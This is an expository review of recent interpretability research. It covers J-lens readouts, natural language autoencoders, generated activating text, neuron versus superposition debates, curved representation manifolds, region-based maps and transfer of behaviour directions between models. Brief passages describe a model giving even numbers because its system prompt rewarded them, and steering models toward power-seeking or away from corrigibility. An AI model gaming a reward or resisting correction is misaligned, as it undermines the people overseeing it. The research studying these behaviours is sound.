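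In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by subtracting average activations. They then split each vector into a part made from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but when the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-lens part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The J-lens therefore seems to find the small part of a concept's representation that the model uses to report on it. In an invited commentary on the study, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda independently replicated some of its findings on an open-weight model.

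A map made only of J-lens directions would have large gaps. Sparse combinations of them never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations, and the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates – October 2026*, reduced the noise by fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readouts. But the basic method still produces only single tokens. A direction for "accepts a false claim after the user objects" would at best give a list of related words, and somebody would have to guess what they had in common.

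### Natural language autoencoders

Whole sentences can express such a concept more precisely. The natural language autoencoder developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

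loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the description that V writes for h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This objective does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text that had produced each activation. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 60–80%.

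The two copies might have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A readable description can still be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, probably because naming the wrong chronicle still helps the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history.

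For the same reason, the reconstructor is unreliable for checking individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for any single text were noisy. True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Checking for recurrence is therefore an easy way to filter claims, although the verbaliser could also repeat a mistake.

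Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they have to check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" by testing its consequences. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and a description of its activation implied that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

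That result is not conclusive, because adding a mouse direction might produce the word "mouse" even if the model had no plan. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description gave a steering vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used, because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

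### Text that activates a direction

Instead of describing a direction, a model can write examples of text that activate it. Researchers often search a large collection of text for such examples, but the collection may not contain a good one. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write them. It receives a direction v and produces a text x. The original model then reads x, and the score is the highest cosine between v and any of the resulting activations h_t(x) at layer 42:

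s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

The writer first learned from activations paired with the text that led up to them, and from sparse-autoencoder features paired with the passages that activated them most. Reinforcement learning then used the score as the reward, so training needed no labels from people or other models.

On activations from unseen documents, a single generated text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 after subtracting the mean activation, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best passage from a collection of 10 million tokens reached only 0.60. The generated texts were also fluent, and a separate language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the original documents.

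De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried 512 features from a sparse autoencoder that they had not used in training. For 89% of these features, the best of eight texts activated the feature, and for about 30% it did so more strongly than any passage in the collection. Another 6.5% stayed inactive in all 64 attempts. Failures were more common for rare features and for features that depend on position. The writer missed 29% of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of features related to topics. A direction for such a feature may not contain enough information about the surrounding text. If so, a model that writes descriptions would also have trouble with it.

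The researchers then compared this method with the others in the table below. For the two steering-vector columns, a language-model judge read eight outputs and tried to pick the vector's concept from ten candidates. Some vectors were differences in means for text concepts, and others were trained on statements that express a behaviour. The last two columns show how often the outputs named something the prompt only implied, either the theme of a short passage or an intermediate step in answering a factual question.

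| Method | Concept vectors | Behaviour vectors | Implied theme | Intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 95.8% | 83.7% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, layer 42 | 85.3% | 71.4% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

Generated text and descriptions did about equally well on steering vectors. Descriptions named implied concepts more often, but they were about four times as long. Combining eight layers improved the J-lens to 15.7% and 41.3% in the last two columns.

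Choosing from ten concepts is much easier than naming one unaided. If a vector represented politeness but politeness was not on the list, a judge might choose "sycophancy". The scores therefore show that the outputs contain useful clues, but a researcher who used the outputs to label an unknown direction would probably make more mistakes than the judge did.

The main advantage of generated text is that a researcher can check it by running the original model. If a text is supposed to activate a direction, but its activation has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction, the example has failed. A description of the direction can't be tested as directly. But the check applies only to the text, not to the label someone infers from it. Suppose eight texts all show an assistant agreeing with a false claim, and all contain the word "absolutely". Running the model can confirm that they activate the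 direction, but it can't determine whether the agreement or the word is responsible. To find out, the researcher could remove the word from some texts and the agreement from others.

The generated texts also lack variety, which makes this problem worse. When a language model wrote feature descriptions from them, the descriptions covered only 38% of the other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from passages in the collection. Labels based on generated texts tend to be too narrow, like "French recipes" for a feature that responds to all French. It therefore makes sense to combine the methods, using a description to suggest a label, generated text to find strong examples, and ordinary passages to show how broadly the label applies.

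### Whether neurons are a better unit

Researchers use sparse autoencoders partly because a model's neurons are hard to interpret directly. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) sets out the superposition view, in which each neuron contributes to several features, and which ones depends on the context. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate these features by learning more features than there are neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead interprets the neurons themselves, but gives them descriptions in several parts because many respond to several distinct patterns.

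Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) he argues that he and others misread it. In one well-known image model, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to reassemble, but he reports that no later neuron does this. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and 7% have two related ones, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

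These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as a single idea that grew, but someone who saw only the final neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. He acknowledges that the estimate changes with such choices and with how many weak activations a researcher includes.

Testing predictions leaves less room for judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, or "experts". When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge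 could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

The first of these tests is fairly easy because it uses random text. A label such as "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. Writing strong examples cannot reveal that a description is too narrow, and neither can the similar test for sparse-autoencoder labels. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

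In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which connects two inputs that seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

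The study read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which can only express single tokens, so some neurons may look simpler than they are. The software and the evangelist share little besides a name, so "John" is a fair label for the word the neuron promotes but a doubtful one for a concept. Changing a fact also usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to it, so a researcher may still have many neurons to interpret even when they are readable.

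That list gets very long in larger models, which is a problem for the neuron view. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original experiment had also left one always-active expert untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A complete explanation of one token could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. This does not show that individual neurons are hard to understand, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as sparse-autoencoder features.

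The choice of text also affects what a direction appears to mean. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text could have another function that appears only in such a situation.

Both sides may be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Gemma 3 fits this view. Its 286,000 neurons write to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has one clear function.

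A map built from directions in the residual stream would therefore still need a way to separate overlapping concepts, even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Neurons could supply many of its labelled directions without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, so a developer who needs a monitor still has reason to train a probe. Lists of neurons can also be incomplete, as in the toxicity experiment where deleting the 500 most closely aligned output vectors hardly changed what the models wrote.

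Better labels would not solve another problem, which is that a vector's effect can change with its strength and with the other vectors added to it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but together steered towards an unrelated one. He trained the vectors to have these effects, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical. Cosine similarity and the score that De Schamphelaere and colleagues used both ignore a vector's length, so neither could distinguish the four uses of Hewitt's vector. Each entry on a map should therefore include the range of strengths at which its label has been tested.

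## Curved structure and maps made of local pieces

One reason a vector's effect can change with its strength is that a concept may lie on a curve. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface of activations a representation manifold. A straight push between two points on a curve leaves the curve and rejoins it only at the far end. If a model arranges sycophancy this way, a straight direction could match the two extremes but miss everything in between.

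### How a straight line can miss a concept

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart and Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only about 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. The midpoint along the circle is between Tuesday and Wednesday, at a distance of 1 from the centre.

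"One day later" has no single direction either. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the arrow from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the first arrow to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), far outside the circle. The difference in means between "tomorrow" and "today" over all seven days would be zero because the arrows cancel, even though the days have a clear order.

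The circle of seven days lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace, so a probe that uses both axes can read the day. But the plane also contains the circle's empty centre, and it doesn't distinguish the points a model normally uses from those it doesn't. A curve makes this distinction and gives each point a single coordinate, its position along the curve.

### Steering along the curve

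In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curve matters for what a model writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged those for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

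They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability is on Friday and much of the rest is on Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs form a circle too. The researchers measured the difference between two outputs p and q by the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every probability first:

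d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

They then compared distances along the two curves. The first two rows of the table show how well distances between outputs correlated with distances between activations, measured in two ways. The last two rows come from the steering experiment described below, where a lower score means more natural outputs.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
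| Correlation, distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Unnaturalness, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Unnaturalness, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look because the researchers supplied the order of the days, months, letters and ages. Distance along any curve through items in a known order grows with the number of steps between them, so distances along two such curves will correlate strongly whenever the steps are fairly even.

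Steering gives better evidence. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with 50 points between the two answers' average activations, first along a straight line and then along the curve. Following the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model favour Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day near the middle.

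The researchers scored each path by measuring how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve and adding up these distances. The distance between outputs p and q is −log(√(p_1q_1) + √(p_2q_2) + …), which is 0 when they are identical. An output split equally between two days is 0.35 away from one that puts all its probability on one of those days. Straight paths scored 2.8 times as high as curved ones on average.

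The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the activations they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75–0.78, compared with 0.23–0.42 for a straight line. The match for ages was weaker, at 0.47 against 0.24. The search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a very different path elsewhere in the model.

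Both kinds of steering end at the same activation, so following the curve doesn't help a developer who only wants the answer "Thursday". The curve matters when steering stops partway, as it usually does with behaviours, since a developer who reduces sycophancy rarely wants the bluntest model possible.

The method also depends on knowing the order of the answers in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the activation curve from unlabelled data, but for scoring it still uses the output curve built from known answers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also argues that steering should follow the geometry of a model's representations, but its experiments cover only numerical settings. It notes that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

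### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with straight directions, but several directions together can still follow a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In compact capture, a small group of features covers the whole curve. On the weekday circle, for example, three features pointing 120 degrees apart could reconstruct every day, because any point on the circle is a positive mixture of at most two of them. In shattering, the circle might instead have seven features, one for each day, with only one active at a time. In dilution, which lies between the two, many features each cover a stretch of the curve and partly overlap.

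Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to a particular final digit and others to the decade. The curve was still there, but reading the features one at a time would not reveal it.

Feature labels can hide the curve that the features form together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a feature for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the features belong to one scale. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words that rhyme with "-ore", running from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to poor ones such as "wire". The features that rebuild this curve have labels such as words beginning with "Port", Norwegian names and statistical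 correlation, and none of the labels is about rhyme.

To recover a curve, a researcher has to find out which features belong together. Cosine similarity is little help, because features for opposite parts of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead modelled which features are active at the same time:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i b_i s_i)

Here s_i is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and b_i reflects how often the feature is active. J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Separate features for Monday and Thursday would have a strongly negative J. A strong J of either sign suggests that two features describe the same curve.

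The grouping method recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. A developer is more likely to want to monitor political bias and uncertainty than weekdays. But the features came from text that the model reads, so they don't show that the model's own answers become more biased or less certain as activations move along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for curves directly. They also treat "manifold" as a working assumption, since it is still unclear whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

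### Dividing the space into regions

Another approach is to cover a curve with short straight pieces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of regions and give each one its own centre and a few directions of its own:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

The vector μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are its directions, and z holds the activation's coordinates within the region. For the weekday circle, a region around Monday might have its centre at (1, 0) and the single direction (0, 1). A point 10 degrees from Monday towards Tuesday is at (0.98, 0.17), so the coordinate z = 0.17 describes it with an error of about 0.02. The error reaches 0.10 halfway to Tuesday, where Tuesday's region begins, so seven straight pieces can follow the circle closely.

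Shafran and colleagues fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of several layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region is a bell-shaped cloud stretched along its own ten directions. The method uses no labels and fits the mixture of clouds to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

One region in Llama covers the word "National". Moving activations towards its centre makes words such as "Museum" and "Championship" more likely, while its directions separate sports leagues, committees and historic registers. A single list of features could contain all these meanings, but it wouldn't record that they share a theme. Broad concepts such as emotions extend over several neighbouring regions. A judge model rated 61% of regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% as sharing one with all three.

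The researchers also measured how much of each activation was interpretable, weighting each part by its length. The average was 96% for regions and 29% for sparse autoencoders. This gap probably exaggerates the regions' advantage, because the tests differed. Human annotators judged whether an activation's position within a region placed it among similar texts, while a language model judged whether existing feature labels fitted the text. Regions also split each activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset, so there is less to interpret, though having two readable parts instead of dozens of features is useful in itself.

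A benchmark that changes one piece of information inside the model gives a fairer comparison. For example, it tests whether intervening on a city's continent changes the model's answers about the continent. The table shows accuracy for sparse autoencoders, regions and DAS, a method that learns a subspace for each task from labelled examples.

| Information changed | Gemma-2-2B: autoencoder / regions / DAS | Llama-3.1-8B: autoencoder / regions / DAS |
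|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 85.7 / 84.2 | 70.6 / 81.6 / 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 / 64.0 / 69.7 | 56.8 / 67.3 / 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 / 60.0 / 67.7 | 57.6 / 62.8 / 64.1 |
| Position of the chosen option | 64.9 / 80.2 / 92.0 | 65.6 / 70.5 / 91.7 |

Regions did better than sparse autoencoders in all eight cases, but DAS was best in six. In Gemma, using only the regions' centres barely changed the results for continent, language and country, but reduced accuracy for the position of the chosen option from 80% to 39%. Information about that position therefore depends on where an activation lies within its region.

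Moving activations towards a region's centre also steered better than sparse-autoencoder features or differences in means in most settings. The scores are hard to compare exactly, because regions were scored on their own set of concepts, while the other two methods shared a set. A plain prompt and a method trained on labelled data both did better than regions. Regions therefore seem more useful for finding structure that nobody has named than for controlling a trait that a developer can already describe.

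### Charts that have to agree

A list of regions doesn't include rules for converting one region's coordinates into another's, so a developer who finds a sycophancy direction in conversations about medicine can't work out which direction corresponds to it in conversations about code. Javidnia's atlas includes these rules, and he used it to measure three problems that could prevent one dictionary of features from working in every region.

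He took about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. He sorted them into 128 charts and kept 32 of the 3,072 dimensions for the coordinates of each chart.

*Jamming* occurs when a chart has too many features for the dimensions that affect the model's predictions. The features then have to overlap. If k directions of length 1 share r dimensions, their squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs, must come to at least

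k²/r − k

For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5. The three concepts placed 120 degrees apart in the earlier superposition example reach it exactly, since each of the six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

Using a weighted version of this formula, Javidnia found unavoidable overlap in 35 of the 40 charts he analysed. He also computed an index of how crowded each chart was. The index correlated with the measured overlap at 0.63 in Llama, but at 0.03 in Qwen 2.5 3B and −0.08 in Gemma 2 2B, so it does not reliably indicate overlap across models.

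*Shearing* is an imperfect match between two neighbouring charts. Javidnia computed two conversions for each pair, one fitted to the activations near their boundary and one based only on the charts' axes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median disagreement between the two in Llama was 0.21. Replacing the learned axes with random ones raised it to 0.64, so neighbouring charts share structure, but imperfectly.

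A loop of conversions has *holonomy* when it does not lead back to the starting coordinates. If a loop turned the sycophancy direction by 30 degrees, the label would refer to a somewhat different direction. Javidnia's holonomy score is 0 when a loop leads back exactly to the start and about 1 for random rotations. It averaged 0.55 in Llama and Gemma and 0.69 in Qwen, compared with 1.00 in Llama with random axes.

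The size of the holonomy score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes, because the score multiplies the disagreements between the two conversions instead of the conversions themselves, with each disagreement written in a different chart's coordinates. Suppose a loop has three charts with two dimensions each, and every disagreement is a turn of 20 degrees, for a total of 60. Reversing one axis of one chart changes nothing about the model, but it changes that chart's turn to −20 degrees and the total to 20. The shearing score does not have this problem.

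Estimation error also contributes to the holonomy. Removing poorly estimated conversions lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.46, though it left only 17 of the original 84 loops. The atlas was incomplete, since its largest connected group contained 90 of the 128 charts.

Javidnia acknowledges that the results depend on how he matched the charts and on his use of linear conversions. The 3,072 numbers in the residual stream already give activation space a global coordinate system, and the results don't contradict that. Whether one list of features can keep the same meanings everywhere remains open, though the shearing results make it plausible that it can't, at least in these small models. Javidnia did not test whether a direction for a behaviour stops working when it is moved from one chart to another, which is what a developer would most need to know.

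### Little direct evidence for curved behaviours

Weekdays, months, letters and ages are the clearest examples of curves. They are unusually easy to study because each has an agreed order and the model can output any position as a word or two. Sycophancy has no such list of positions. Wurgaft and colleagues say it remains untested, and mention its geometry only with the qualification "were it to exist".

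The closest direct test, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), covers other behaviours. It compared straight and curved steering for eight traits, including power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and rudeness. The curved method computes extra coordinates from products of the activation's numbers, moves in a straight line in those coordinates, and converts the result back to the original space, where the path is curved.

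Curved steering had a larger effect than straight steering in 10 of 16 combinations of trait and model, a smaller effect in 5, and the same effect in 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of choosing power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it raised the rudeness score by 26 points, compared with 86. In Phi-3.5-mini, it raised corrigible choices by 93 points, compared with 2 for straight steering. That gap is so large that the straight vector may have been a poor one. Both models are small, and the corrigibility and power-seeking tests used multiple-choice questions.

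Raval and colleagues also measured curvature directly, by dividing the distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance. On the weekday circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. However, they measured the straight line in their learned model's compressed coordinates, while the curved distance depends on how much those coordinates stretch when converted back into activations. A flat space stretched tenfold would therefore have a ratio of 10. Their method also lengthens paths through areas with little data, so a high ratio isn't clear evidence of a curve.

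*PersonaManifold* (2026) reports a curved arrangement of personas and uses a similar ratio to predict when curved steering will help. For pairs with a low ratio, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide. If the same holds for sycophancy, a straight vector could work well for small corrections even if the full range of the behaviour is curved.

The evidence on sycophancy mostly concerns straight directions. Genadi and colleagues' near-perfect linear probe doesn't rule out a curve, because a straight boundary can separate two parts of a curve. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted how strongly reasoning models leaned towards a user's suggestion, explaining 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest model tested. This suggests that activations record degrees of sycophancy. A curve would need such degrees, but they can also lie along a straight line. *Rewriting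 or Reweighting?* refers to "behavioral manifolds" for sycophancy and repetition in 23 models, but it approximates each manifold with a flat subspace, so it can't show whether the manifolds bend.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) argues that the boundary between hallucinated and correct answers is curved. A linear probe detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but projecting out the probe's direction did not prevent hallucination, and later layers soon rebuilt the signal. A curved boundary could explain these results, but they could also occur without one if the model stores the same information in several directions, as the toxicity and sycophancy experiments suggested.

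*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) steered each cluster of activations differently and cut toxicity by up to 43% relative to a method that applies one linear map and shift at each layer. This is good evidence that toxic prompts differ from one another, but separate clusters need not lie on a curve. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a fully nonlinear method on Qwen2.5-7B, and its toxicity scores were close to those of an existing method when the outputs of both were equally on topic.

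Straight directions therefore remain a sensible default for all three behaviours, with separate directions for different kinds of behaviour. Researchers could test this directly for sycophancy, starting with answers that people had ranked from frank to sycophantic. They would fit a line and a curve to the activations at most of the levels, then check which better predicted the activations at the levels they had left out. Steering to those missing levels would show whether the curve also produced the right degree of flattery.

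## Carrying a map to another model or a later training stage

A map of a model starts to go out of date when the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Relabelling thousands of features for every new model takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to carry existing maps over instead. Carrying a map to a separately trained model is harder than carrying it to a later version of the same model, because the coordinates of separately trained models have no fixed relation to each other.

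### Why the coordinates do not match

Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations. In model A, a flattering text has the activation (2, 0) and a hostile text has (0, 1). In model B, the same texts have the activations (0, 2) and (−1, 0), which are A's activations rotated by 90 degrees. The direction for flattery is therefore (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Copying A's flattery direction into B would give the direction opposite to hostility.

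Real models can differ in this way because little in training ties a concept to particular axes of the residual stream. Models from different families also split text into different tokens, and their activations often have different numbers of dimensions, which leaves the cosine between their directions undefined. Researchers can still match one model's space to another's by running both on the same texts.

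### Borrowing labels from a reference model

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reference model whose features already have labels. Its "Concept Atlas" catalogues about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, each with an automatically written description.

They ran the reference model and a new model on the same 500,000 passages. For each passage, they kept only the highest value that each feature or neuron reached, so they didn't have to match tokens. This gave a table A_c for the reference model and a table A_s for the new one, with one row per passage. They then looked for the matrix T that best converts one table into the other:

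minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

The first part adds up the squared errors over the whole table. The condition on T prevents it from stretching the space, so it acts like a rotation or reflection. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. When the tables have equally many columns, a singular value decomposition solves it directly: if A_sᵀA_c = USVᵀ, then T = UVᵀ. With model A as the reference in the example above,

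A_sᵀA_c = [0, −1; 4, 0] and T = [0, −1; 1, 0]

This T turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the correct direction for flattery in B.

To search the new model for a concept, a researcher writes a query q with a 1 for each relevant reference feature and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying T by q, scaled to length 1, gives a score for each neuron in the new model. For "chess", the top-scoring neurons in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B responded to passages about chess positions and chess software. The list of scores s is also a steering vector:

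a′ = (a + λs) · ‖a‖ / ‖a + λs‖

The fraction restores the activation's original length. When Puri and colleagues steered Llama towards dogs and cats, a joke about a scarecrow became one about a cat that joins a band.

They tested the translation in three ways. First, they checked whether the translated versions of 100 random reference features picked out the same passages in the new model. The AUROC was 0.81–0.86 in the layers they tabulated. Average precision, which depends mostly on the top of the ranking, was 0.36–0.49, compared with 0.046 for guessing and at most 0.24 for the four other methods they tried.

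The second test measured whether a query could find a particular neuron. For each of 454 neurons in one layer of Llama, they generated texts about its concept, averaged the reference model's features over those texts, and translated the result. A neuron ranked first scored 1, one ranked second scored 1/2, and so on. The average was 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.015 for guessing. Ordinary linear regression, which is free to stretch the space, scored only 0.03, so the restriction on T seems to help a great deal. The queries came from texts, not feature descriptions, so the test doesn't check whether the descriptions are correct. A wrong description in the reference model will also be wrong in every model that inherits it.

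In the third test, they steered towards ten concepts and measured how much more often the continuations expressed them, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. The best steering strength gave 24% in GPT-2, 25% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 85% when they steered several layers of Llama at once. Random directions gave less than 2% in each case. However, the score doesn't penalise bad writing. For example, steering towards "Reddit comments" made Llama repeat that it wasn't sure it understood the joke.

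With this method, it takes much less work to find where a new model represents familiar subjects, but it is less clear that the method can carry over a behaviour. The published examples are mostly topics, such as London, sleep and chess. One query concerned secrets and deception, but recognising deception is different from producing it, as is also true of toxicity.

### Shared coordinates for ten behaviours

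Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, carried over the behaviour directions themselves. They used 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, as landmarks. A direction v in any model has 300 anchor coordinates, which are its cosines with the anchors' activations:

u = Â v / ‖v‖

Each row of Â is one anchor's activation, after subtracting the anchors' average and scaling the result to length 1. If the flattering and hostile texts above were the anchors, and we skipped the subtraction, the direction for flattery would have coordinates (1, 0) in both models. The 90-degree turn doesn't change these coordinates, because it turns the direction and the anchors together.

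Kim and Han computed differences in means for ten behaviours in several source models, converted them to anchor coordinates and averaged them into one list c per behaviour. A new model only has to read the anchors. Multiplying c by the transpose of the new model's anchor table gives a direction in its own space:

v_new = Â_newᵀ c

This is an approximate inverse. It can only produce combinations of the anchors' activations, and it is biased towards directions along which the anchors vary a lot.

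Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer in each model that maximised the similarity. The average between Gemma and the other four families was only 0.19.

Next they trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of prompts in the source models and tested them on a held-out model. Excluding Gemma, the average AUROC for telling positive from negative prompts was 0.95, and for sycophancy it was 1.00. A classifier that sorted prompts into the ten behaviours was right 83% of the time, compared with 16% in Gemma.

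The ten-way result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because eight of the ten sets of prompts each came from a different benchmark, and recognising the benchmark was enough to identify those behaviours. The classifier often confused gender bias with racial bias, the only two sets from the same benchmark. The examples were also all prompts, so the tests measured what the models read and not how they answered.

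Steering is better evidence that something useful carried over. With directions reconstructed from the other four models, increasing the steering strength from −5 to +5 raised Mistral's refusal rate by 22 percentage points on familiar prompts, and by 43 and 46 points on two new benchmarks. Steering also changed sentiment and emotion as intended, but its effect on bias was inconsistent. The researchers did not report a steering test for sycophancy.

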